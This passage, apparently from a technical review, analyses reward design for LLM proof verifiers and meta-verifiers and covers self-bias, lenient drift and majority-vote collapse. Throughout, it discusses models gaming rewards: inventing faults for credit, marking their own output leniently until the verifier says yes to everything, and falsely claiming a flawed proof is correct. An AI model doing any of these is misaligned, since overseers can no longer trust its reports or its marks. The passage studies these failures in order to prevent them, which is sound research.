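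They read whole proofs because the earliest mistake is not always the one that matters. One of their examples is a proof that, among all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Step 5 contains a sign error that is easy to repair. The fatal error comes in step 9, where the proof shows that any shortest curve would have to be a circle but never shows that a shortest curve exists. A verifier that rejected this proof because of the sign error would have reached the right verdict but missed the reason the proof fails.

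The meta-verifier is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It compares a verifier's output with the expert's notes, which it must treat as correct, and does not judge the proof again. A fault the verifier reports matches one in the notes only if it points to the same step, gives essentially the same reason, and is supported by the proof's text. The meta-verifier then gives the verifier one of four marks. The verifier gets 1 if it finds all the relevant errors without adding significant false ones, and 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses a recoverable one or adds a minor false one. It gets 0.5 if it rejects the proof for reasons that match the expert's poorly, and 0 if its verdict is wrong.

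The table applies DeepSeek's reward and this one to the circle proof, assuming that an expert would give the proof 0 on DeepSeek's scale and that every rejection comes with a score of 0.

| Proof analysis | DeepSeek's R_V | Kong and colleagues' reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reports steps 5 and 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports only step 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Reports only step 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports only an invented fault | 0 | 0.5 |
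| Reports no faults | 0 | 0 |

The comparison with expert notes rewards completeness, but it still gives half credit for an invented fault. If a proof's flaw is hard to find, the verifier might accept the proof in fifteen attempts and reject it for an invented reason in the sixteenth. The sixteenth attempt would then get the highest reward in its group, and GRPO would reinforce it. Under DeepSeek's reward, all sixteen would earn zero and the verifier would learn nothing from the proof. The comparison may also penalize a valid objection missing from the expert's notes, because the meta-verifier treats them as complete.

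Gpt-oss-120b agreed with human assessments of the verifiers' outputs 96.7% of the time. Kong and colleagues call the task relatively straightforward once the expert's analysis is available.

### Right verdicts with weak reasons

Kong and colleagues tested 11 models as verifiers. They first scored only the verdicts, then used the meta-verifier to score the reasons as well. The table shows five of the models. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the score on sound proofs and the score on flawed ones, so a verifier can't do well by accepting or rejecting everything.

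| Verifier | Sound proofs accepted | True negative rate, verdict only | True negative rate, reasons included | Balanced F1, reasons included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 47.9 |

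DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best balanced F1 and the best true negative rate once reasons counted. Across all 11 models, counting reasons lowered the true negative rate by an average of 12.3 points. A verdict-only test therefore overestimates how well models understand why a proof fails, the same weakness DeepSeek had identified in its first reward.

We can't tell from the size of this fall how many rejections had bad reasons, because the benchmark uses the four marks as its scores and a correct rejection with a poor explanation still gets 0.5. GPT-5.5 lost 18.2 points, so its correct rejections averaged about 0.75. The data in the table would fit if almost all of them found the fatal error with some omissions or additions, or if about half were perfect and half poor.

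Claude Opus 4.8 lost only 2.9 points, so when it rejected a flawed proof, its reasons usually matched the expert's closely. But it accepted most of the flawed proofs, and a meta-verifier that only checks reported faults would not catch those. GPT-5.5 found more of the flaws but also wrongly rejected more sound proofs. Kong and colleagues classified 94 of its 95 wrongful rejections as excessive strictness. The model often treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error.

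### Does rewarding the reasons improve a verifier?

Kong and colleagues tested the idea more directly by using their meta-verifier to train a verifier. They started with the open model Intern-S2-Preview-35B, and the full training set included about 2,000 expert annotations. They compared a version rewarded only for its verdict with one that received the four-level reward for its reasons. They then added harder annotated proofs, and after those about 1,200 flawed proofs that models had repaired using the experts' suggestions. Finally, they used pessimistic verification, accepting a proof only if all eight independent runs accepted it.

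The table gives the results on 94 held-out proofs. It measures only whether the verdict was correct.

| Version | Sound proofs accepted | True negative rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| Harder annotated proofs added | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
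| Repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Eight runs that must all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Rewarding the reasons raised the true negative rate by 4.8 points over the verdict-only reward, and the share of sound proofs accepted stayed about the same. In one respect, this is better evidence for meta-verification than the rise in DeepSeek's quality scores, because expert labels determine the result. But the gain amounts to fewer than five of the 94 proofs, and Kong and colleagues report no margin of error for it. The repaired proofs made a much larger difference, raising balanced F1 by 12.7 points. They corrected a training set in which flawed proofs outnumbered sound ones.

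The two studies also measure different effects. DeepSeek reports better reasons with no change in score accuracy, while Kong and colleagues report better verdicts and don't show whether the reasons improved in this comparison. They also trained their verifier against notes from human experts, which DeepSeek's meta-verifier doesn't receive when it checks an analysis. Their result supports rewarding accurate reasons in general, but it doesn't show that a meta-verifier without those notes would give the same benefit.

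### Can the chain of checkers stop there?

If a verifier needs a meta-verifier because it makes mistakes, the meta-verifier might need a checker too, and so on without end. Shao and colleagues answer that reviewing reported faults is easier than finding them, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. They don't give figures for either claim. To justify stopping at the meta-verifier, they must also assume that the easier task makes it more reliable and that its remaining errors are small enough to leave unchecked.

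The claim that checking is easier is convincing for concrete errors. To find the gap in the induction proof, a reader has to question each step and think to try 9. Once someone has pointed to 9, confirming the gap takes one line of arithmetic. A counterexample is a short way to show that a proof fails, but there is no equally short way to show that a proof has no faults.

Other objections are harder to check. If the objection is that step 12 does not follow from step 11, the meta-verifier may have to work out the missing argument before it can reject the objection. It also has to decide how serious the fault is. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), Huang and Yang describe a verifier that classifies faults as critical errors or gaps in justification. In their experience, it seldom missed critical errors, and the faults it called critical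 almost always needed some revision but were not always critical. They didn't measure how often this happened. A meta-verifier checking such an analysis would easily confirm that something needed fixing, but it would still have to decide whether the proof deserved 0 or 0.5.

Experiments with people give the claim some support. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions in mathematics, reading and reasoning. On the mathematics questions, accuracy was 66% when participants answered directly, 83% when they first compared two earlier answers, and 91% when they also read two critiques of those answers. The time per question stayed at around 15 minutes.

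Much of the final gain disappears when the comparison accounts for the effort spent on the critiques. With about the same total effort, a majority vote among people who had compared only the answers reached 87% on the mathematics questions. The advantage of reading critiques over this vote ranged from 0 to 4 points across the five tasks, each with only 64 questions. The participants' task, choosing the right answer to the original question, also differs from deciding whether a reported fault in a proof is real.

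When Wen and colleagues gave the same kind of task to language models, critiques of critiques had a small and inconsistent benefit. On difficult questions from a mathematics benchmark, Google's Gemma 2 9B was right 26.1% of the time after comparing two answers and 26.9% after also reading two critiques. On a benchmark about common misconceptions, its accuracy fell from 40.0% to 34.7%. The models' accuracy depended heavily on the quality of what they read. When both inputs at the level of critiques were wrong, Gemma recovered the right answer in 4.8% of cases, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B in 1.6%. These are small, older models without special training for the task, so the percentages are weak evidence about DeepSeek's meta-verifier. They do show that a task people find easier is not automatically easier for a model.

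Even if checking a reported fault is easier, the meta-verifier can still be unreliable. The best published figure, the 96.7% agreement for gpt-oss-120b, depends on the model seeing the expert's analysis. When the same model had to verify proofs without that analysis, it rejected only 38.7% of the flawed ones. The 96.7% figure shows that the model can compare two explanations accurately, but it is weak evidence about a meta-verifier like DeepSeek's, which has to work out for itself whether an objection is valid.

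DeepSeek's meta-verifier also has the weakness it was meant to correct in the verifier. Its training rewards a correct quality score but doesn't check the reasons for that score, so it could learn to give a bad analysis the right low score while inventing problems with it. This is less harmful than an invented fault in a proof analysis, since the verifier's reward uses only the score and the generator never has to repair a proof based on the meta-verifier's comments. But no other model checks the meta-verifier, so it is trustworthy only as far as it generalizes from the training examples scored by experts to new analyses.

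Adding more levels is unlikely to solve this. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, judging critiques of critiques of critiques improved people's accuracy slightly, by 3 points in mathematics and 6 in English. When people judged output from a stronger model on harder mathematics questions, the extra level lowered their accuracy from 70% to 66%. For Gemma, it raised accuracy on mathematics by less than half a point.

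An extra checker of this kind can't help with faults the verifier misses. Suppose a verifier reads 100 flawed proofs, rejects 70 for valid reasons, rejects 10 for invented ones and accepts 20. A perfect meta-verifier would identify the 10 invented reasons, but under DeepSeek's rules it would approve the verifier's analyses of all 20 proofs it wrongly accepted. A checker of the meta-verifier would then confirm that the meta-verifier had followed its rules.

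Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. Their system, based on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 IMO. Its fine-tuning data included 52,016 examples of meta-verification, but at the contest it relied on repeated verification without a separate meta-verification step. In a later test on 30 other problems, it accepted a proof whose claimed optimum was wrong, as an explicit counterexample showed. Three versions of Nemotron had each judged the proof eight times and given it full marks every time, so a meta-verifier with DeepSeek's rules would have had no reported faults to check.

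A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave that proof 0 out of 7, so models from other developers could detect what Nemotron missed. But using other models doesn't always work either. On the system's actual contest proofs, both the Nemotron verifiers and this jury gave about 32 points, while the official graders gave 30. The difference came entirely from two proofs that the graders gave one point each, and Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a blind spot that the model judges share.

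## Bias when one model writes and judges the same proof

Model judges from different companies can overlook the same error, and the overlap should be greatest when the judge and the author are the same model. Using one model for both jobs is still attractive, because it saves the cost of running a second model and because a stronger judge may not exist. Researchers often call the drawback "self-bias", but that term covers three separate problems:

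- **Overclaiming:** a model writes a proof, assesses it in the same response and passes it too easily.
- **Similarity bias:** a verifier is more likely to accept a wrong solution if it resembles the solutions the verifier would write.
- **Lenient drift:** a model that trains on its own marks raises its reward by marking more generously.

Overclaiming and similarity bias can occur in a finished model, whereas lenient drift only occurs during training.

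### Overclaiming in a single response

Shao and colleagues noticed overclaiming while looking for ways to improve proofs over several rounds. The generator could repair a proof when an external verifier listed its faults. But when they prompted the generator to write and analyse a proof in a single response, it tended to label the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They don't report how often this happened.

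The comparison doesn't establish the cause, because the verifier had two advantages. It had been trained to find faults, and it hadn't just written the proof. A generator that skips a seemingly obvious step still has its own reasoning in its context when it assesses the proof, and it may repeat the assumption. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having the same model assess the same proof twice, once right after writing it and once in a new conversation. Shao and colleagues don't report such a test.

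This bias may come more from the reward than from a lack of skill. In DeepSeek's training procedure, the generator starts as a copy of the verifier, so it has already learned to look for faults. A reward based only on the proof score gives it no incentive to apply that skill to its own work, because the self-analysis doesn't affect the score. DeepSeek therefore rewarded accurate self-analysis as well.

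Reading the proof in a separate step doesn't fully solve the problem. When Dekoninck and colleagues had models judge finished proofs from the *Open Proof Corpus*, every model except Qwen3-235B-A22B was less accurate on its own proofs than on other models' proofs. This result alone doesn't prove favouritism, because a model could also be less accurate if it is too strict with itself or if its errors are unusually hard to find.

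### Accepting errors that look familiar

Measuring favouritism requires an independent measure of quality. Suppose a judge gives its own proofs an average of 0.90 and other models' proofs 0.75, while experts give the same two groups 0.80 and 0.65. The judge's averages are both 0.10 above the experts', so its own proofs score higher only because they are better. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that comparing a judge's scores for its own and others' outputs without such a control can suggest self-bias where none exists.

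Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, avoided the simplest form of this mistake by looking at wrong solutions separately. They studied 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, including school mathematics, the AIME contest, Sudoku, logic puzzles, science and general knowledge. All the tasks have answers that a program can check, and none asks for a proof. They compared three conditions:

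- In self-verification, a model judges its own solutions.
- In intra-family verification, it judges solutions from other models in its family, such as a larger Llama 3 model judging a smaller one.
- In cross-family verification, it judges solutions from other families.

For each pair of models, they measured the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. They also calculated the "verifier gain", which estimates how much a verifier would help if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted a solution:

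verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − solver's accuracy

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of its correct solutions. The gain then depends on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Accepted solutions that are correct | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12) = 81.8% | 21.8 points |
| 60% | 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.24) = 69.2% | 9.2 points |
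| 90% | 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 60.0% | 0 points |

A verifier that accepts wrong solutions as readily as correct ones adds nothing. In a test on 144 pairs, the calculated gain predicted the actual improvement well when the solver had up to ten attempts.

Among the 21 models with post-training (which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or reasoning model), better solvers had higher false positive rates on solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly lower rates on solutions from other families. Self-verification gave the smallest gains and cross-family verification the largest. Post-training widened the difference. It raised the Qwen3 models' average accuracy as solvers by 35.4% but also made them more likely to accept their own wrong solutions.

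Lu and colleagues then embedded the solutions of 12 models, turning each text into a list of numbers that reflects its content, and measured how similar the lists were. The more a verifier's solutions resembled the solver's, the more of the solver's wrong answers it accepted. Their second measure of similarity was the probability the verifier assigned to the solver's text, adjusted for how predictable that text was to all the verifiers. The false positive rate again rose with similarity, with a slope of +0.238 within families and +0.459 between them. As similarity rose, verifier gain fell between families (−0.183) but hardly changed within them (+0.043).

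The false positive rate could rise with the similarity between generator and verifier even if style had no effect, so these results don't show that a familiar style makes verifiers accept more wrong answers. A model's own wrong answers are all on problems it failed to solve. A weaker model's wrong answers include many on problems the verifier can solve, and the verifier can reject those by working out the answer. Similar models probably fail on similar problems, so the verifier can reject fewer of their wrong answers this way.

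Lu and colleagues suggest another reason for the small gains from self-verification. Some models may already correct the errors they can detect while writing a solution, which leaves them little to gain from checking it again. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

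Some of the cross-family pairs are also related, because the four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model. This probably makes the advantage of an unrelated verifier look smaller than it is.

The evidence of favouritism is weaker for proofs. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had seven model judges score five solver models' proofs of 272 university-level problems. Experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the same proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. Every judge scored every solver, so the researchers could control for both a judge's general leniency and the quality of the proofs. After they did, the preference for proofs from a judge's own model family was small.

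General leniency was much larger. On average, Claude Opus 4.5 scored proofs 0.18 higher than the experts did, DeepSeek-V3 0.20 higher, Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 higher and Llama 4 Maverick 0.36 higher. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, compared with 67.7% for the experts. An average over all proofs could still hide a tendency to miss the errors that a judge's own model family makes, which matters most when the judge's marks are used as a reward.

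### How a shared model learns to mark generously

Lenient drift can occur only if the verifier's marks feed back into the verifier. Dash, Clavier and colleagues at the AI company Cohere studied this in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), using instruction following rather than proof writing because they could check the marks independently. A prompt might ask for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". Another model turns each prompt into a checklist of yes/no questions, and the verifier answers each question for each response. The reward depends on the share of items that pass.

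Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a small Cohere model, and used the current version of it as both generator and verifier. They tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that simple programs can check. Its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, although the reward it gave itself rose. They call this "always-yes collapse", because the verifier comes to answer yes to almost every question about every response. All responses then get the same reward, so the generator can't learn which ones are better.

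They identify two mechanisms. The first is correlated priors. The verifier starts with the generator's habits and assumptions, so it is likely to be overconfident about the responses the generator most easily produces. Testing the verifier on other models' responses could miss this weakness.

The second, gradient coupling, arises because each training update changes the generator and the verifier together. Suppose half of a generator's proofs are sound, and the verifier accepts 90% of the sound ones and 50% of the flawed ones. The average reward is 0.70. Two different changes would raise it to 0.80:

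| Change | Sound proofs | Flawed proofs accepted | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Better proofs | 75% | 50% | 0.80 |
| More lenient verifier | 50% | 70% | 0.80 |

If the verifier's parameters are fixed, training can raise the reward only by improving the proofs or by finding flawed proofs that the verifier scores too highly. If the generator and verifier share parameters, training can also raise the reward by making the verifier more lenient, and the reward does not favor better proofs over leniency. In this example, leniency can raise the reward further, because the original verifier would give 0.90 to a generator that wrote only sound proofs, while a verifier that accepted everything would give 1.00.

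Another experiment by Dash and colleagues helps separate the two mechanisms. They used the starting model as a fixed verifier, so the generator and verifier began with the same tendencies, but training updated only the generator. The IFEval score didn't collapse, but after 200 steps it was 73.83%, almost exactly where it began. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the verifier, the score rose to 82.41% over the same number of steps.

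This suggests that gradient coupling caused most of the fall, although the collapsed run was twice as long. The fixed copy shared the generator's tendencies and was also a weak judge. Either could explain the lack of improvement, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

### Keeping a shared verifier strict

Dash and colleagues tried to keep the shared model without the collapse. They collected several yes/no votes on each checklist item to reduce random errors, and added two terms to the training objective:

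total objective = generator reward + λ_v × verifier accuracy − λ_p × yes-rate on failed responses

The weights λ_v and λ_p set how much each term counts. The accuracy term rewards the model for matching labels on a separate set of responses. Some of these are "gold" examples with known labels. Others are "replay" examples, recent responses from the generator that the model labels by its own votes. A replay example is labeled a pass if at least 75% of the votes are yes, a fail if at most 37.5% are, and is left unlabeled otherwise.

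The last term penalizes yes votes. It applies only to responses that failed at least one checklist item, and within those, only to items with at least one yes vote. Penalizing every yes vote would also discourage the verifier from accepting good responses.

After 100 steps, the results were:

| Stabilizers | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| None yet (starting model) | 73.89% |
| Gold examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77% |
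| Gold examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56% |
| Replay examples added, 3 votes | 76.27% |
| Replay examples added, 8 votes | 77.02% |

The order makes sense because a heavy penalty makes the verifier accept too few proofs, and replay examples expose it to the generator's current errors. But each improvement amounts to only about four of the 541 prompts. All four runs used gold examples, so they don't show whether the other measures would work without trusted labels. They were also much shorter than the run that collapsed, so they can't show that the stabilizers prevent a collapse at step 400. Even the best result was well below the 82.41% that the model reached in 200 steps with gpt-oss-20b as a separate verifier.

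The sizes of these effects may not carry over to proofs, since the study used one small model and one kind of task. Gradient coupling should, because it depends on shared parameters and not on what the verifier is marking. It would be harder to notice with proofs, because no simple program can check them the way IFEval checks instruction following. A rising average proof score would look like progress until experts marked a sample.

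DeepSeek's meta-verifier would not stop the drift either, since it normally approves any analysis that reports no faults. The expert proof scores are the closest counterpart to the gold examples.

### Training on one's own majority vote

A model can also reward itself without writing an assessment. The most common method is to sample several answers to a problem, treat the most frequent answer as correct and reward the attempts that reached it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews this and other self-generated rewards as part of a survey of 58 studies.

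The method can work surprisingly well at first. In one of the studies, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of problems at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 12 and eight attempts give 15, 15, 15, 7, 9, 20, 31 and 4. The majority answer, 15, is wrong, so three attempts are wrongly rewarded. The other five are also wrong but get no reward, so five of the eight rewards are correct. The published figures imply that about 87% of rewards were correct even when the majority answer was wrong.

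Such training can raise accuracy when the training set is small. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2%, although Gupta and Joshi caution that this model may have seen the problems before. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), which they review, found that with larger training sets, every self-generated reward it tested eventually led to collapse, by about step 1,000 even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In a run from another study, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose.

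This bias arises because the reward favours whatever the model already prefers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes how training then concentrates the model on its initial majority answer. Accuracy improves if that answer is right, but otherwise the model becomes more confident in its error. Average accuracy can hide the losses. Across three models in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 21.6% of problems became unsolvable after training and only 0.7% became newly solvable, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

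*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation for the difference between small and large training sets. Problems share the model's parameters, so reinforcing an answer to one problem slightly shifts the answers to all the others. With enough problems, these shifts can amplify each other until the model collapses, giving the same answer to everything. In Ding's mathematical model, collapse begins at a number of problems roughly proportional to 1/λ², where λ is the strength of the coupling between problems. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction of change prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Models that started out confident did not collapse in the simulations.

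Gupta and Joshi conclude that a small amount of outside checking recovers most of the loss. When one system accepted a majority answer only if a formal Lean proof confirmed it, the trained model averaged 35.40% on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% when it trained on the true answers. In another study, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Methods that stabilized training without outside information only delayed the collapse.

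Proofs have no short final answer to vote on, so these results don't directly apply to proof training. But a system can take a vote among several verifier runs. If most of them miss the same gap, training on the vote reinforces the flawed proof, just as it would reinforce a wrong majority answer.

### What separation can fix

Using separate models to write and judge proofs addresses some of these problems but not others. The table summarizes the expected effects of each arrangement, which are partly inferred from the mechanisms because no experiment has compared all the arrangements on proofs.

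| Who marks the proof | Overclaiming | Similarity bias | Lenient drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator, in the same response | Present | Present | Present if its marks are its reward |
| A frozen copy of the generator | Partly removed | Present | Removed |
| A separately trained model from the same family | Removed | Mostly present | Removed if its labels are independent |
| A model from another family | Removed | Reduced | Removed if frozen or trained on independent labels |

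A frozen verifier removes gradient coupling completely, because the generator's updates can't change how it marks proofs. It does nothing about correlated priors, however, and it can't adapt if the generator learns to exploit its weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison in which the reward was "self-certainty", a measure of how confident a model is in its own text. The generator learned to exploit a frozen scorer near step 100, while a scorer updated along with the generator resisted exploitation for 150 steps. In other studies, longer runs with an updated scorer also collapsed.

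A separate verifier that keeps training can learn from the generator's new errors, but it needs labels that don't depend on its own leniency. If it trains on its own unchecked verdicts, it can become more lenient even though it shares no parameters with the generator.

DeepSeek's arrangement falls between these cases. Training the verifier and the generator in turn avoids the direct coupling in *Soft-SVeRL*, but because they share a starting point, they probably miss many of the same errors. In the most demanding tests, the final generator also verified its own proofs. It was no longer training, so it could not become more lenient, but running one model repeatedly can't be relied on to find an error it consistently misses.

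Of these options, only using a model from another family directly targets similarity bias. The benefit of changing families is hard to measure because the new model usually differs in strength too. For example, gpt-oss-20b was a much better verifier than the frozen copy of Command R7B, but it is unclear from the experiment how much of that was due to its coming from a different family.

Different families are also not independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading model judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. Under the standard formula for equally correlated votes, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between any two judges:

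effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 2

Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise the total above 1/0.44, or about 2.3 votes. Such a panel can catch mistakes peculiar to one model, but it offers little protection against errors that most models miss, such as those in the two IMO 2026 proofs that judges from four developers overrated.

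## Rewarding a generator for judging its own proof accurately

To make the generator as strict with its own proofs as with others, DeepSeek had it write a self-analysis after each proof, in the same format as a proof analysis, and based about a quarter of the reward on it. Shao and colleagues use this formula:

R = R_format · (0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · ms)

Here s is the verifier's proof score, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and ms is the meta-verifier's quality score for the self-analysis. R_format is 1 if the response contains both parts in the required form, and 0 otherwise. The term multiplied by 0.24 works like the verifier's own reward, except that the target is the verifier's score instead of an expert's.

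Suppose a proof has a minor error and the verifier gives it 0.5. A self-analysis that reports the error and also gives 0.5 earns a reward of 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.62. One that reports no errors and gives 1 earns 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.50. The meta-verifier gives both analyses a quality score of 1, because it approves an analysis that reports no faults, so only the gap between the self-assigned score s′ and the verifier's score s lowers the reward for overclaiming.

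The table gives the reward for eight combinations, assuming that the format is correct and the meta-verifier applies its rules without mistakes.

| Proof, according to the verifier | Self-analysis | s | s′ | ms | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Claims it is correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct | Invents a minor error | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Minor errors | Admits them | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
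| Minor errors | Claims it is correct | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Minor errors | Gives the right score for an invented error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Fatal error | Admits it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Fatal error | Reports it but calls it minor | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Fatal error | Claims the proof is correct | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Reporting an error always earns the generator more than denying it, but fixing the error earns the most. A generator that finds a minor error can raise its reward from 0.62 to 1.00 by fixing it before it finishes. Shao and colleagues intended this, because they wanted the model to improve its proof by reasoning about how it is rewarded instead of by "blind trial-and-error".

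A higher proof score also earns more than a lower one, whatever the self-analysis contains. The worst reward for a correct proof is 0.76, and the best reward for one with minor errors is 0.62. This ordering holds only if the self-analysis weight is below one third. If the proof score had a weight of 0.6 and the self-analysis 0.4, a proof with admitted minor errors would earn 0.70, more than the 0.60 for a correct proof with a worthless self-analysis. Shao and colleagues don't explain how they chose the weights of 0.76 and 0.24, and Moshkov and colleagues later dropped the self-analysis term from their reward.

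### A small weight with a large effect on hard problems

The 0.24 matters most on problems that the generator can't yet solve. Suppose it writes four proofs of a theorem and all four have fatal errors. If the reward were only the proof score, every advantage would be zero. With the self-analysis term, one honest admission among the four changes this:

| Self-analysis | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
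| Admits the fatal error | 0.24 | +1.73 |
| Claims the proof is correct (three attempts) | 0 | −0.58 each |

If all four proofs in a group fail and only one response assesses its proof honestly, that response gets the same advantage as a single correct proof among three failures would if only the proof score counted. This is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the small weight on the self-assessment score. GRPO also reinforces every token of the response, so the failed proof becomes more probable along with the honest assessment of it.

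The advantages change once one attempt succeeds. If the success earns a reward of 1, an honest failure earns 0.24 and two false claims earn 0 each, the advantages are +1.68, −0.17, −0.76 and −0.76. Training then makes the honest failure slightly less probable and the false claims much less probable.

### The generation prompt

The prompt calls for a detailed solution followed by an evaluation of it, and includes the verifier's marking rules. The generator therefore has the criteria for scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, including the rule against citing a result without proving it. The prompt also states that the model can already rate its own solutions, and instructs it to keep fixing the problems it finds until it can make no further progress.

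The model may give itself a 1 only if it fails to find any problem. If it finds one that it can't fix, presenting the problem openly is "totally ok" under the instructions. The worst response in the instructions is a wrong solution that the model claims is correct, whether it is lying or hasn't checked. The instructions also include the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

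This warning overstates what the formula does. No response earns a negative reward, so a generator that makes a false claim only misses out on 0.12 if the errors are minor and 0.24 if there is a fatal one. It loses nothing if the verifier also misses the error.

The warning may still help at the start of training. GRPO can reinforce an honest admission only if one appears in at least one attempt in the group, and a model that always claims success never makes one. The warning could make such admissions more likely. Shao and colleagues don't compare prompts with and without the warning, so its contribution is unknown.

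### Agreement with the verifier

The consequences described from here through the discussion of giving up come from analyzing the formula, and Shao and colleagues did not measure them.

The formula compares the generator's self-assigned score with the verifier's score, which may be wrong. If the verifier gives a fatally flawed proof a 1, the generator earns 1.00 for claiming the proof is correct but only 0.76 for admitting the fatal error. Describing the error as minor would earn up to 0.88. If the verifier wrongly gives a correct proof a 0, the generator earns nothing for accurately calling it correct. It would earn 0.24 for inventing a fatal error if the meta-verifier also accepted that error.

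So the generator learns to predict the verifier's verdict, which amounts to honesty only when the verifier is right. For flawed proofs, we can work out how reliable the verifier has to be. Take 100 fatally flawed proofs, of which the verifier rejects 80 and accepts 20:

- A generator that always claims success earns 20 × 1.00 = 20.
- A generator that always admits the fatal error earns 80 × 0.24 + 20 × 0.76 = 34.4.

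A generator earns more by admitting that its proof is flawed than by claiming it is correct, as long as the verifier rejects more than half of flawed proofs. The 8-billion-parameter ProofVerifier rejected only slightly more than half of those in its own test set. Even a verifier that is reliable overall can miss particular kinds of error nearly every time, and for proofs with those errors the reward favours a false claim of correctness.

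The generator's context includes its own reasoning, so it may be able to identify some errors that the verifier misses. It might have tried several times to prove a lemma, failed, and then written that the lemma is clearly true. If it reports this gap and the meta-verifier confirms it, that is good evidence that the proof score s is too high, but the formula doesn't use this evidence to correct s.

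DeepSeek avoided a more serious flaw by giving the verifier only the problem and the proof, not the self-analysis. The generator therefore can't lower its proof score by admitting an error or raise it by overpraising the proof. If the verifier also read the self-analysis, admitting a subtle error could draw attention to it and lose the generator most of its reward.

### Why the score is not a probability

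A self-assigned score of 1 doesn't mean that the generator is certain. Suppose the verifier will give a proof a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise. If the generator reports s′, its expected score for accuracy is:

p · s′ + (1 − p) · (1 − s′)

This is linear in s′, so its maximum is always at one end of the range. The generator should report 1 if p is above one half and 0 if it is below. A generator that is 55% sure and one that is 99% sure therefore report the same score.

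A quadratic rule works differently. It subtracts the square of the error, and the expected score is then highest when the report equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The table compares the two rules for a proof that has a 70% chance of passing:

| Reported score | Absolute error (DeepSeek) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
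| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with such a rule. The model gives an answer and a confidence q. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. They prove that the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and reporting the true probability that it is correct. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model they rewarded only for correct answers. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. On mathematics problems, the gap was 0.10 instead of 0.26.

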